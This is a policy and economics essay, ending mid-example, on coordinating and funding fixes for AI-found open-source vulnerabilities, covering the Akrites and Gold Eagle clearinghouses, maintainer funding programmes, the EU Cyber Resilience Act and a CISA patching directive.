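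Francis Perron, who directs the response team, confirmed on the oss-security list that a report goes through four steps:

1. Akrites takes in the report.
2. The team removes duplicates and checks that the flaw is real.
3. Engineers prepare a patch, if possible with the project's maintainers.
4. The project, the distributions and Akrites publish the flaw and the patch together.

For the last step, Akrites plans to use existing channels, such as the private mailing list where Linux distributions receive finished fixes early so they can test their packages. The platform builds on VINCE, a system Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 for coordinating vulnerability reports, and uses AI models to spot duplicates and draft patches.

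A maintainer should therefore receive one checked report with a patch. On the assumptions used for curl, each fix would then take six hours of work, compared with about 37 hours when 15% of reports are real, as at curl.

Akrites may still be slow. For flaws in the response team's own software, OSS-SIRT's *Security Policy* allows up to 90 days before publication by default. If the team applied the same default to other projects, the limit would be three times as long as GNOME's 30-day embargo.

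By mid-August Robinson had received thousands of reports, of which an estimated 30% were duplicates. He gave no count of patches. The platform was due to start accepting automated reports in September. If 1,000 reports arrived, 300 were duplicates and half of the rest were real, the work would take 6,300 hours, assuming four hours to check each unique report and ten to repair each real flaw. That would take about two months if each of the 19 founders lent one engineer full time, or about a week if each lent ten. Engineers who don't know the code would take longer, so Akrites depends heavily on how many people its members lend.

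### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order, as quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, calls for "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) says the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, uses the government's existing powers and resources, so it has no authority to make a company hand over the vulnerabilities it finds.

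Under the order, as summarised in Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate scanning so that participants don't search the same code twice. It is then supposed to confirm flaws, decide which ones need repair first and help distribute the patches. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software that screens and sorts submissions, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Akrites has engineers to write patches, but Gold Eagle mainly ranks flaws and passes on information, leaving the repair to the vendor or maintainer.

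The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws, but it published no figures. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement left open how companies would join and how the government would protect what they submitted. It added that bank regulators might refer to Gold Eagle in future guidance. Banks could then feel obliged to take part, even though the scheme is officially voluntary.

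### When nobody answers

Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages. When a rumour spread on oss-security that it would take over any project that repaired flaws too slowly, Wheeler quoted the announcement, which limits this role to packages with no active maintainer. Pipping replied that nobody had defined "active", and asked how many weeks without a fix would count as inactive. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, guessed that Akrites might use the method in *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), an attempt to find unmaintained packages with millions of weekly downloads. Akrites had not adopted a definition.

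Taking over a package also requires control of its name, because programs fetch updates by name from registries. Akrites' founders include GitHub, which owns the main JavaScript registry, and Sonatype, which runs the main one for Java. If they released a repaired version under the old name, it would reach everyone who installs updates automatically. But an attacker would want the same power, as the xz back door showed. Releasing the repaired copy under a new name is safer, but it reaches only the people who notice it.

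Akrites promises fixes only for the latest version of an abandoned package. As with PHP, people on old versions may have to rewrite part of their software before they can install the patch. Robinson also hopes to find stewards, organisations that would look after such projects permanently.

A maintainer who is active but refuses AI-written reports is a different case. Akrites says fixes return to each project on its maintainers' terms, so a GNOME project with Loupe's rule could turn away an Akrites report if AI had helped write it. Akrites's paid engineers could write a short report by hand, though. Catanzaro didn't have time to do this for 100 reports, but a shared team might. If the maintainer still refuses, Akrites can offer the patch to distributions. The White House release on Gold Eagle contains no plan for either situation.

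### Fixes for everyone and fixes for members

Other pools formed in the same months. Poireault lists Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat started in May to repair the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use, and OSERA, an alliance that an open-source foundation for the financial sector set up in June. According to SecurityWeek, Chainguard's Athena brings together more than two dozen financial and technology organisations to deal with flaws before they become public. Akrites sends its patches back to the original project, where everyone can use them. A repair that a company makes only for its customers' old versions, or gives to a coalition first, protects fewer people, at least for a time.

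The economist James Buchanan described goods of this kind in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). A club good can serve many people at once, but its owners can keep others out, and it gets worse when too many people use it. His example was a swimming pool. Each new member reduces everyone's share of the cost but adds to the crowding, so the best size for the members is reached when the saving from one more person just offsets the extra crowding.

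At a clearinghouse the club good is early warning, and the crowding is the risk of a leak. Suppose a pool costs 10 million a year, split equally, and each additional member raises the expected loss from leaks by 25,000 for every member. With N members, each pays

10,000,000 / N + 25,000 × N.

Each member's total is lowest at N = 20, where it is 1 million, and would be 2.6 million with 100 members. Members who choose the size that suits them ignore outsiders, who also lose when a flaw leaks and might value an early warning more than some members do.

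The club could have more members if it told each one only about flaws in software that member uses. If each organisation that knows of a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% when five know and 33% when 40 know.

The patch is a public good once the project publishes it, so nobody needs to join Akrites to get it. Members can pay for time to prepare and for influence over which software the engineers repair first. These benefits make the pool easier to fund, but they also give members a reason to want a long gap between the warning and the public release.

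### Will members share what they find?

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled two companies sharing security information in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), when US industries were forming groups to exchange such information. In their model, what one company learns also protects the other, so each spends less on security when they share. The overall level of security can still rise, and each company can get the same security as before for less money. But unless companies are rewarded for sharing, each does better by keeping its own information and using the other's.

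Suppose two companies would each lose the equivalent of 100 days of work in a successful attack. As in the earlier example, x days of security work reduce the chance of an attack succeeding to e^(−x/10). If one company shares its work, the other benefits from half of it. Each company chooses the number of days that is best for itself.

| | B shares | B does not share |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A works 15 days, B 15 | A works 23 days, B 12 |
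| A does not share | A works 12 days, B 23 | A works 23 days, B 23 |

The risk is 10% in every case, so sharing saves work without making either company safer. If B shares, A saves three days by withholding its findings. If B doesn't, A works 23 days whether or not it shares. Even if both share, each works less than the 18 days that would be best for the pair and would lower the risk to 6.7%.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, where companies compete for customers, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more in competitive industries. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume a company gains when a rival's security improves.

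Akrites partly solves the problem by requiring members to send engineers, since a member can't easily hide that it has sent nobody. It is much harder to check whether a member reports everything it finds, but members have a stronger incentive to report than in the 2003 model. A company that reports a flaw in a shared library gets a patch that others helped to write, and it no longer has to reapply its own patch to each new release. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had contacted Chainguard because their AI models found flaws the banks were not equipped to fix, which gives such banks good reason to report. I expect more free-riding on repairs, where a member can lend one junior engineer and wait for the others' patches.

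Some members also sell repaired versions of open-source software, so a good free patch competes with their product. When Akrites launched, Mehran Farimani of RapidFort, a founding member, warned against fragmenting open source behind proprietary barriers. The other founders that sell fixes have made the same promise, though the founding documents describe no penalty for withholding fixes.

### A target for thieves

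Attackers have broken into databases of unfixed flaws before. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal list of unfixed flaws in 2013. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had used a stolen password to read private entries in the Firefox bug tracker, including 53 that described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these, and the thief used one of the other ten to attack users. In January 2024 intruders spent a few days in a system where CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle, kept security assessments of chemical plants, though CISA found no sign that they had taken data.

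The founders reply that the same flaws would otherwise sit in many companies' files. Whether pooling helps depends on how much those files overlap. Suppose 20 companies each hold 100 flaws, and each year a thief has a 2% chance of breaking into each company and a 5% chance of breaking into the pool. If all 20 lists are the same, the chance that somebody steals the list from at least one company is 33%, so the pool is much safer. If the lists are all different, thieves steal an average of 40 flaws a year from the separate companies, but 100 from the pool. Akrites estimates that 30% are duplicates, which is closer to the second case. A pool also adds one more copy of the flaws unless members delete their own.

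Faster repairs reduce the danger more reliably. A pool that receives 500 real flaws a month holds about 1,500 unfixed flaws if repairs take three months, and 500 if they take one. Robinson planned a security audit before the platform opened. He also prefers open-weight models for analysis because the team can run them without sending unfixed flaws to an outside company.

### Secrecy, and who hears first

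Embargoes have failed often enough that Akrites should plan for leaks. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company from its early-warning programme for leaking details of a flaw. Researchers planned to publish the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early. PHP's embargo broke in October 2026 after its patches had gone to distributors.

When Akrites launched, Jonathan Corbet, the editor of LWN, argued that a flaw a language model can find is no longer secret, so confidentiality may only delay the fix. One person replied that, in their experience, even the best models need guidance from someone who knows the project once the easy cases are done. Another wanted a short private period so that maintainers could look for similar flaws.

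Duplicate reports to Akrites give a rough idea of how many flaws have more than one finder. If 30 of every 100 reports repeat an earlier one, the reports describe 70 flaws. If each repeated flaw has two reports, 30 of the 70, or 43%, had a second finder. If each has five reports, as in the example that Wheeler quotes from the Akrites site, about 11% did. Both estimates cover only about two months, and finders who use similar models will overlap more. Corbet therefore seems right about a large minority of flaws but wrong about most. An embargo of a few weeks fits these figures better than one of 90 days.

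Large companies have often learned of vulnerabilities first. Cloudflare repaired its servers before Heartbleed was announced, while Yahoo's were still leaking passwords a day after the announcement. Many small cloud hosts learned about Meltdown from the news, after their biggest competitors had been preparing for months. In its letter, Akrites promises to help operators of critical infrastructure protect their systems before attackers can strike, and it measures success by the patches people install.

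When a hospital or power company patches early, the people it serves are safer too, whether or not they belong to Akrites, which is a good argument for warning such organizations early. The distributions' mailing list is a useful precedent because it gives early access to groups that pass the protection on to many users. Akrites could likewise choose whom to warn by how many people depend on them, and charge dues for something other than early warnings. Otherwise a small hospital might hear about a flaw later than a large bank.

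### Flaws in government hands

Governments have kept software flaws secret for their own use. The NSA exploited one in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tool. The thieves published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the attack that hit Britain's National Health Service used it to spread.

The NSA had found that flaw itself. With a clearinghouse, the worry is that a government might exploit flaws that others report to it in good faith. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry shares reports with bodies connected to China's main intelligence service, and Microsoft suspected that the rule had helped state hackers. The evidence is circumstantial, but it makes the worry about Gold Eagle reasonable, because the order gives the NSA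 a role.

US agencies have a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. They reported disclosing 39 flaws this way in fiscal year 2023 but didn't publish how many they kept. The NSA can scan open-source code with its own models, so it would learn little from a report about a public library that it couldn't find out itself. It would learn much more from reports about a company's private code or from a ranked list of unfixed flaws.

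A public rule requiring Gold Eagle to send every submitted flaw to the software's maintainer at once, and barring agencies from using it in the meantime, would answer much of this. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share findings. Robinson wants Akrites to be a neutral international body and has talked to officials in the US, the EU and Japan. But its founders have promised to coordinate with governments, so maintainers abroad will want to know whether a flaw they discuss with Akrites can reach Gold Eagle before it is patched.

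## Paying maintainers: public and corporate subsidies

Akrites brings outside engineers to open-source projects. Governments and companies can also pay a project's own maintainers, who usually know the code better.

A subsidy does the most good where the work is worth far more to other people than to whoever would otherwise pay for it, and where the money leads to work that would not have happened anyway. Suppose an extra dollar of security work is worth $20 to the users of one library and $5 to the users of another. A grant to the second library can still do more good. If the first library's sponsors cut their own spending by 90 cents for every dollar granted, each dollar adds only 10 cents of work, worth $2 to users. If the second library's sponsors cut theirs by 10 cents, each dollar adds 90 cents of work, worth $4.50.

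### When a grant replaces other money

In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Varian showed that under some conditions a subsidy changes nothing. Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review this neutrality result and prove a version of it. Suppose three companies each give a library $100,000 a year for security. The government then taxes each of them $50,000 and gives the $150,000 to the library. If each company halves its gift, the library still gets $300,000 and each company has as much left as before. The companies chose that division before the tax, so they choose it again.

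The result holds only if the tax falls on companies that already give, it takes less from each than the company was giving, and the companies care only about the library's total budget. Money from an outsider usually displaces less. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Public Goods* show that a sponsor that pays none of a grant's cost is in effect richer, so it normally cuts its gift by only part of the grant. It cuts by the full amount if money for other purposes is always worth the same to it, as in Varian's model of system reliability. In that model, company A did 23 days of work on a shared system. If a public agency paid for ten of those days, A would do 13, and the agency would have to pay for more than 23 before reliability improved.

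Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested whether compulsory contributions displace voluntary ones. The 108 students played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens and could put any number into a shared fund. Theory predicted that each would contribute three. In some games, everyone had to contribute two tokens as a tax and could then add more. With complete displacement, the average contribution, including the tax, would have stayed the same. It rose by 0.57 tokens, so players cut their voluntary contributions by 71.5% of the tax. Andreoni also cites studies of real gifts, including gifts to public radio, that put displacement between 5% and 28%. At these rates, a $100,000 grant to a project with willing sponsors would add between $28,500 and $95,000 to its total funding.

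None of this evidence concerns software. One explanation for why subsidies displace only some private gifts is that people enjoy giving for its own sake. Companies probably enjoy it less, so their gifts may be easier to displace. A subsidy can't displace gifts to a project that has no sponsors, although the project's volunteers may cut their unpaid hours.

### The least protected project

Varian showed that when security depends on the weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. Suppose company A would lose the equivalent of 100 days of labour in a failure and a volunteer would lose 20, with the same relation between work and risk as before. The volunteer stops working after seven days, when the risk is 50%, and A gains nothing by doing more work on its own part.

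A can pay the volunteer to work more days. Each step then costs A two days of labour, one for its own part and one for the volunteer's, and A gains by continuing until both parts have had 16 days of work. The risk falls to 20%, and A's total cost, including expected losses, falls from 57 days to 45. If the volunteer stops doing unpaid work once A starts paying, A has to pay for all 16 of the volunteer's days, and its total cost falls only to 52. A would gain nothing by paying company B from the earlier example, because B already does 16 days without being paid to.

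Grants should therefore go to projects that many others depend on and whose maintainers have little time or little at stake. The criteria in the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Applications Open* come close to this. They favour technologies that are widespread and "vulnerable", meaning that important work lacks sufficient funding or that other structural problems prevent it. The rules also exclude activities that another public body already funds, which helps avoid displacing other public funding.

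### Four programmes

The Sovereign Tech Fund, started in 2022, is the German agency's main programme. It awards maintenance and development contracts that start at €50,000 and last six to 24 months, according to Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*. By June 2026 it had provided over €24.6 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about €400,000 each (Nestor (2026), in *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*). The agency also has programmes that pay individual developers and look for serious flaws, and it paid for the audit of PHP's code.

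An application takes about six months to become a contract. The minimum also excludes small jobs. The image library in the first example needs 40 hours of work, which would cost €4,000 at €100 an hour.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in funding from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers handle the growing number of security findings. Alpha-Omega had already made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" and that maintainers needed help with triage.

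Alpha-Omega gave the PHP Foundation a grant to pay one full-time engineer for six months to triage reports and help the maintainers of PHP packages. The engineer, Volker Dusch, took time off from another job to do it.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund makes much smaller payments. Its fourth round invested over $500,000 in 50 projects, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. Each project gets $6,000 during a three-week training course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after 6 and 12 months. Companies such as Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe contribute to the fund.

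Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund is the largest of the four by face value. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic promises organizations that help maintainers $35 million in Claude credits, starting with a few large pilot grants. The credits are for patching widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations.

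| Programme | Amount | Recipients | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Fund | Over €24.6 million by June 2026 | More than 60 projects | Paid maintenance and development |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million, March 2026 | Open-source projects and foundations | Staff, tools and expert help |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, fourth round | Over $500,000 | 50 projects | $10,000 each, training and cloud credits |
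| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million, August 2026 | Organizations that help maintainers | Credits for Claude |

### Credits and wages

Maintainers can use computing credits to search for flaws, test reports and draft patches. Unlike wages, credits don't replace the income a maintainer loses by taking a day off from another job.

In *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) paired students in New Zealand as a rich and a poor player in a weakest-link game. Players could give each other either unrestricted money or direct contributions to the other's side of the shared good. Theory predicted the same result either way, but unrestricted money worked better when the two were fairly equal, and direct contributions worked better when one had 8.25 units and the other 1.75. Rich players who could choose preferred direct contributions, even when these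 were not in their interest.

A large software company and a volunteer are very unequal, which gives some support for help that can only be used for security. A contract that pays for hours of security work qualifies, just as credits do.

The better choice depends on which stage of the work is the bottleneck. Suppose a group of volunteer projects has 3,000 unchecked reports, half of them real, and 9,000 hours a year for security. Checking a report takes four hours and repairing a real flaw takes ten, so each fix takes 18 hours, including the four needed to check a false report. A funder has $1 million. Scanning costs $100 per new report, half of the new reports are real, and an engineer costs $100 an hour. Suppose also that if maintainers instead spent the money on AI help with their existing reports, checking would take one hour and repair five.

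| Use of the $1 million | Flaws fixed in a year | Reports still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 2,000 |
| More scans | 500 | 12,000 |
| Wages for triage and repair | 1,056 | 889 |
| Credits for triage and repair | 1,286 | 429 |

More scans add no fixes because the maintainers already have more reports than they can check. Hiring engineers adds 556 fixes, more than doubling the total, at $1,800 in wages for each extra fix. If the new engineers don't know the code and take twice as long, they add only 278.

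Credits do even better than wages in this example, but only because of the time they are assumed to save. They are the better option if they cut the time per fix from 18 hours to less than about 8.5. The quick repairs pancake made to radare2 suggest that this is possible, even though many of the AI-written patches needed reworking. A team that can't agree on a repair, as happened at PHP, would save much less time.

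Scanning becomes worthwhile again once maintainers clear their backlog of reports. If they then had no spare hours, each fix would cost $200 for scanning and $1,800 for labour, so the best use of $1 million would be to spend $100,000 on scans and $900,000 on wages. If they had plenty of spare hours, the money would only need to pay for scans, at $200 per fix.

The same assumptions give a rough cost for clearing Anthropic's backlog. On 2 November, about 4,460 of the flaws it had reported had no known patch. If all of them were real, checking and repairing them would take about 62,000 hours and cost $6.2 million, half of the March grant. That is about 92 hours for each of the 680 projects that received reports. GitHub's $10,000 would pay for 100 hours, and the German minimum would pay for 500. The hard part is finding someone in each project who knows the code and has time for paid work.

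### What funding has achieved

The most careful measurement so far is the July 2026 study by Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency. It covers 12 code repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects: the Python Package Index, RubyGems, Fortran and curl. Domenech Burin matched them with 62 unfunded repositories that had similar popularity and numbers of dependents. A statistical model then estimated how active each funded repository would have been without the money, based on how activity in the unfunded repositories had changed since 2015 and how closely the funded repository had followed it before its contract.

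| Measure, per quarter | Estimated change with funding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (individual code changes) | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if funding had no effect. Domenech Burin interprets the first four rows as evidence that funding increases activity, and finds no significant effect in the other three. The funding seems to have led existing contributors to do more work.

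With seven measures, a few may pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by seven, and only commits and new issues still pass. The result for closed issues is too uncertain to tell whether funding helped with the backlog. The rise in new issues could mean more interest from users, a growing backlog or more low-quality AI-written reports. The apparent fall in releases may be chance, but it deserves a closer look because a patch protects users only after a release.

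The contracts also differed, since curl's paid for work on 122 known bugs and the Python contract mainly paid for new features. Rejected applicants would have made a better comparison group, but they had not consented to research. Domenech Burin describes the estimates as indicating the direction of the effects, not their precise size. The study did not measure the number of vulnerabilities or the time taken to fix them, so it does not show whether the software became safer.

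It offers only indirect evidence on whether payment drives volunteers away. The number of contributors hardly changed, but volunteers may have stayed and worked fewer hours. Domenech Burin notes that volunteer projects have traditionally discouraged talk about money, so paying one member might cause resentment. But a third of the more than 500 maintainers in an agency survey received no pay, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025).

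The study's averages combine the months under contract with the months after, so they don't show whether the extra activity lasted. The programmes are short. PHP's grant required Dusch to prepare a plan for the period after the first six months, and GitHub holds back $4,000 of each grant for later check-ins. Public money can also be irregular. The Sovereign Tech Agency warned applicants of delays of several months because Germany had no approved budget for 2025. A single grant suits work that a project can finish, such as building automated tests, but triage continues as long as reports arrive, so it needs smaller and steadier payments.

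### Who should pay, and who decides

Many people think companies that profit from open source should pay for it. Tech.eu cites a European Commission estimate that open source adds at least €65 to €95 billion a year to the EU economy. Most users never pay, and the money that does come in is spread very unevenly. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million.

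Supporters of public funding can agree that companies ought to pay but doubt that they will, because each gains by waiting for the others to pay. A tax would require them all to contribute. At $100 an hour, a $4 tax on each of the thousand companies that use the image library would pay for the 40 hours of work, which would save each company ten hours. Nobody knows exactly which companies use which library, so general taxation is a rough substitute, though it also charges people who gain little.

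Governments can also match what companies give. Matching makes each company's dollar go further, which gives companies a reason to donate more instead of less. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that small matching grants always leave everyone better off if all parties already contribute, and may do so even if some don't.

There is a separate argument for charging AI companies, whose models produce many of the reports that maintainers have to check. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped fund the March grant. But a voluntary gift doesn't grow with the number of reports, so it gives a company little reason to send fewer or better ones.

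Public funding may soon grow in Europe. The Sovereign Tech Agency is piloting an EU version of its fund, and its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, asked developers which technologies matter most. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) calls for at least €350 million over seven years. That minimum averages €50 million a year, less than 0.1% of the lower estimate of what open source adds to the EU economy.

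Another objection is that whoever pays will decide what a project works on. In December 2026 the FreeBSD Foundation announced €464,160 from the agency for nine pieces of work meant to remove obstacles to large companies using the FreeBSD operating system (Dickison (2026), in *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*). Some of the work is on security, such as getting security updates to users faster, but some improves Java support and tools for running virtual machines. Volunteers who care about other uses might have chosen different work.

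The agency's rules limit this risk. Applicants propose the work, and they must belong to the project's community or have its endorsement. The FreeBSD Foundation also manages the work itself. Projects can still drift towards the work funders prefer, especially if funders judge them by commits, which are easy to count and produce.

Credits restrict a project more than cash does. Anthropic's credits can only be spent on Anthropic's models, so a project that comes to rely on those models may have to pay or change its tools when the credits run out. Credits are also useless to maintainers who reject AI, such as those of GNOME's Loupe. Those maintainers might accept wages to check their code by hand, but a funder that offers only credits can't help their users.

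## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: the case for and against a mandate

A government can require security work instead of paying for it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) does this for most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Cars, aircraft and medical devices fall under other EU laws.

### Whom the Act binds

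Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that puts a product on the EU market under its own name. The Act applies only to commercial supply, which includes charging for software and may include selling support at a profit or requiring users to hand over personal data. A project that gives its code away and earns nothing from it falls outside the Act, even if many companies build the code into their products. People who contribute code to someone else's project are also exempt.

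Under the Act, whether a maintainer counts as a manufacturer doesn't depend on how the project financed its development. A maintainer can therefore take a grant from the Sovereign Tech Agency or Alpha-Omega without becoming a manufacturer, but one who sells support for more than it costs to provide may become one.

Stewards, such as foundations, fall between the two groups. They provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it going. A steward must have a written security policy that encourages the project's developers to handle vulnerabilities and share information about them.

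| Duty | Manufacturer | Steward | Non-commercial project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws | Since 11 September 2026 | If involved in development | None |
| Repair flaws, including those in components | From 11 December 2027 | None | None |
| Have a security policy | From 11 December 2027 | From 11 December 2027 | None |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

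It is unclear when stewards have to start reporting. Only the Act's article on manufacturers' reports applies early, and the stewards' duty is in a different article, which applies from December 2027. But *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) both describe stewards as already covered.

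### What manufacturers owe for other people's code

From December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over every component they use, including free ones from volunteers, and to deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maintainer, repair the flaw and share any fix it has written. This roughly matches Tim Mackey's position that responsibility stays with whoever ships the product.

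Manufacturers also have to list a product's components in a software bill of materials. National authorities can collect these lists to work out which open-source components the EU depends on, which would help governments decide which projects to fund. However, the list only has to cover top-level dependencies, so it may leave out obscure libraries that those dependencies rely on.

Under the Act, security updates must be free, separate from new features where technically feasible, and automatic by default where applicable. Manufacturers must provide them for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. The Apache study supports separating security updates from new features, because organisations installed small updates much faster than large ones.

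The Act would have done little for the websites that went offline during the PHP emergency, because it doesn't generally cover the people who run websites. It does cover makers of routers and other devices that contain PHP, but their repair duties don't apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless those products are substantially modified afterwards. The cutoff applies to each unit separately, so a router sold in 2028 falls under the Act even if the model dates from 2025.

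### Does the Act require AI scanning?

The Act never mentions AI scanning, and its drafters wanted requirements that don't depend on a particular technology. They listed several ways a manufacturer can check a component: look for the CE marking (the label that shows a product meets EU rules), check whether the component gets regular security updates, search public vulnerability databases, or run extra security tests. One of these may be enough if the risk is low, so a manufacturer can do its due diligence without scanning anything.

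Two other requirements point towards scanning. Products must reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and manufacturers must carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews". A testing programme is hard to call effective if it misses a serious flaw that anyone could find in an afternoon with a free model. No court has ruled on this, and the answer may come from technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so a standard that required automated code analysis would have much the same effect as a law, without amending the Act.

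The Act bars member states from setting extra cybersecurity conditions for selling the products it covers, so an individual country could not require scanning for everything sold within its borders. Any buyer, including a government, can still demand more for its own purchases.

### Reporting begins with an attack

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). It applies to "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused the flaw without the system owner's permission (the Act, quoted in Brombach, *CRA Reporting*, 2026). A manufacturer that learns of such a case must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, then a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

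The notification goes through a confidential platform to ENISA and a national response team, so Brombach's description of it as a public report is misleading. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but can delay doing so, for example during coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users. This could lead more of them to install patches, since direct emails to network owners raised the rate of Heartbleed patching by nearly half.

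Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the platform was live. Results may take a while, since ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications and the Commission's review of the platform are due by September 2028, and a review of the whole Act is due by December 2030. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated text still has its original date of November 2024. Brombach and Sistany, both writing in September 2026, still gave December 2027 as the start of the main duties.

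Sistany objects that a manufacturer can know about a flaw for years, rate it as serious and ship the product anyway, without having to report it until somebody exploits it. Flaws that researchers find in good faith don't trigger the duty either, so AI scanning by itself creates nothing to report. PHP's developers noticed the memory flaw in 2024 and had proof in August 2026 that it was dangerous. If the duty had covered them, the 24 hours for reporting would have started only with the first confirmed break-ins on 24 October, three days after the patches.

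A compliance specialist told Sistany that this underrates the Act, because a company has good reason to fix what it finds before an attack forces it to report within a day. Sistany accepts that the incentive exists but thinks it mostly changes the order of repairs, since the company has no more engineers than before. The incentive would also lead the company to fix flaws that outsiders are likely to find ahead of those that would do the most damage. But Sistany concedes that the two groups overlap more as scanners improve. For example, PHP's flaw was deep in the engine, and four outside teams found it in one summer.

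Regulators use attacks as the trigger for reporting because attacks are easier for them to see than what a company's engineers know. Reporting an unfixed flaw early is also risky, because it creates another copy of the details for someone to steal. ENISA's platform will hold details of unfixed flaws that attackers are using. The security company AISLE (2026) announced that it had reviewed the platform's code with AI, so one public body is already using AI scanning without a rule that requires it.

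### The US directive

Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, applies to US federal civilian agencies. It concerns the last of the five steps, installing patches on systems that agencies already run. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that determine how urgent a flaw is:

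- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

The resulting deadlines run from 3 to 60 days. The least urgent flaws have no deadline, and agencies can wait until the system's next major upgrade to fix them. In the most urgent cases, agencies must also check whether attackers have already got in.

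Sistany points out that the deadline runs from the flaw's listing in the KEV catalogue or the agency's discovery of it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. This is the only rule Sistany examined that bases a duty to repair on what an organisation itself knows. It works because agencies already had to feed data on their vulnerabilities into a shared dashboard. An agency can't avoid a deadline by keeping quiet about a flaw, and CISA can also see if it looks for flaws less.

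Like the EU Act, the directive doesn't require AI scanning of source code. Agencies must keep up an existing programme that checks their internet addresses for known weaknesses in running systems. It is also unclear how strictly CISA will enforce the deadlines. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, an earlier directive made agencies report their progress but did not penalize those that missed deadlines.

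### When penalties discourage looking

A tougher law might penalize companies for shipping flaws they know about. Sistany, drawing on Rescorla, calls this a "tax on looking" because the easiest way to comply is to know about fewer flaws.

Suppose a scan costs a company 5,000 and finds 20 flaws, each of which costs 5,000 to repair. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose 60,000 to attacks through these flaws, including 40,000 through the three worst. The last column adds an expected penalty of 10,000 for each known flaw left in the product.

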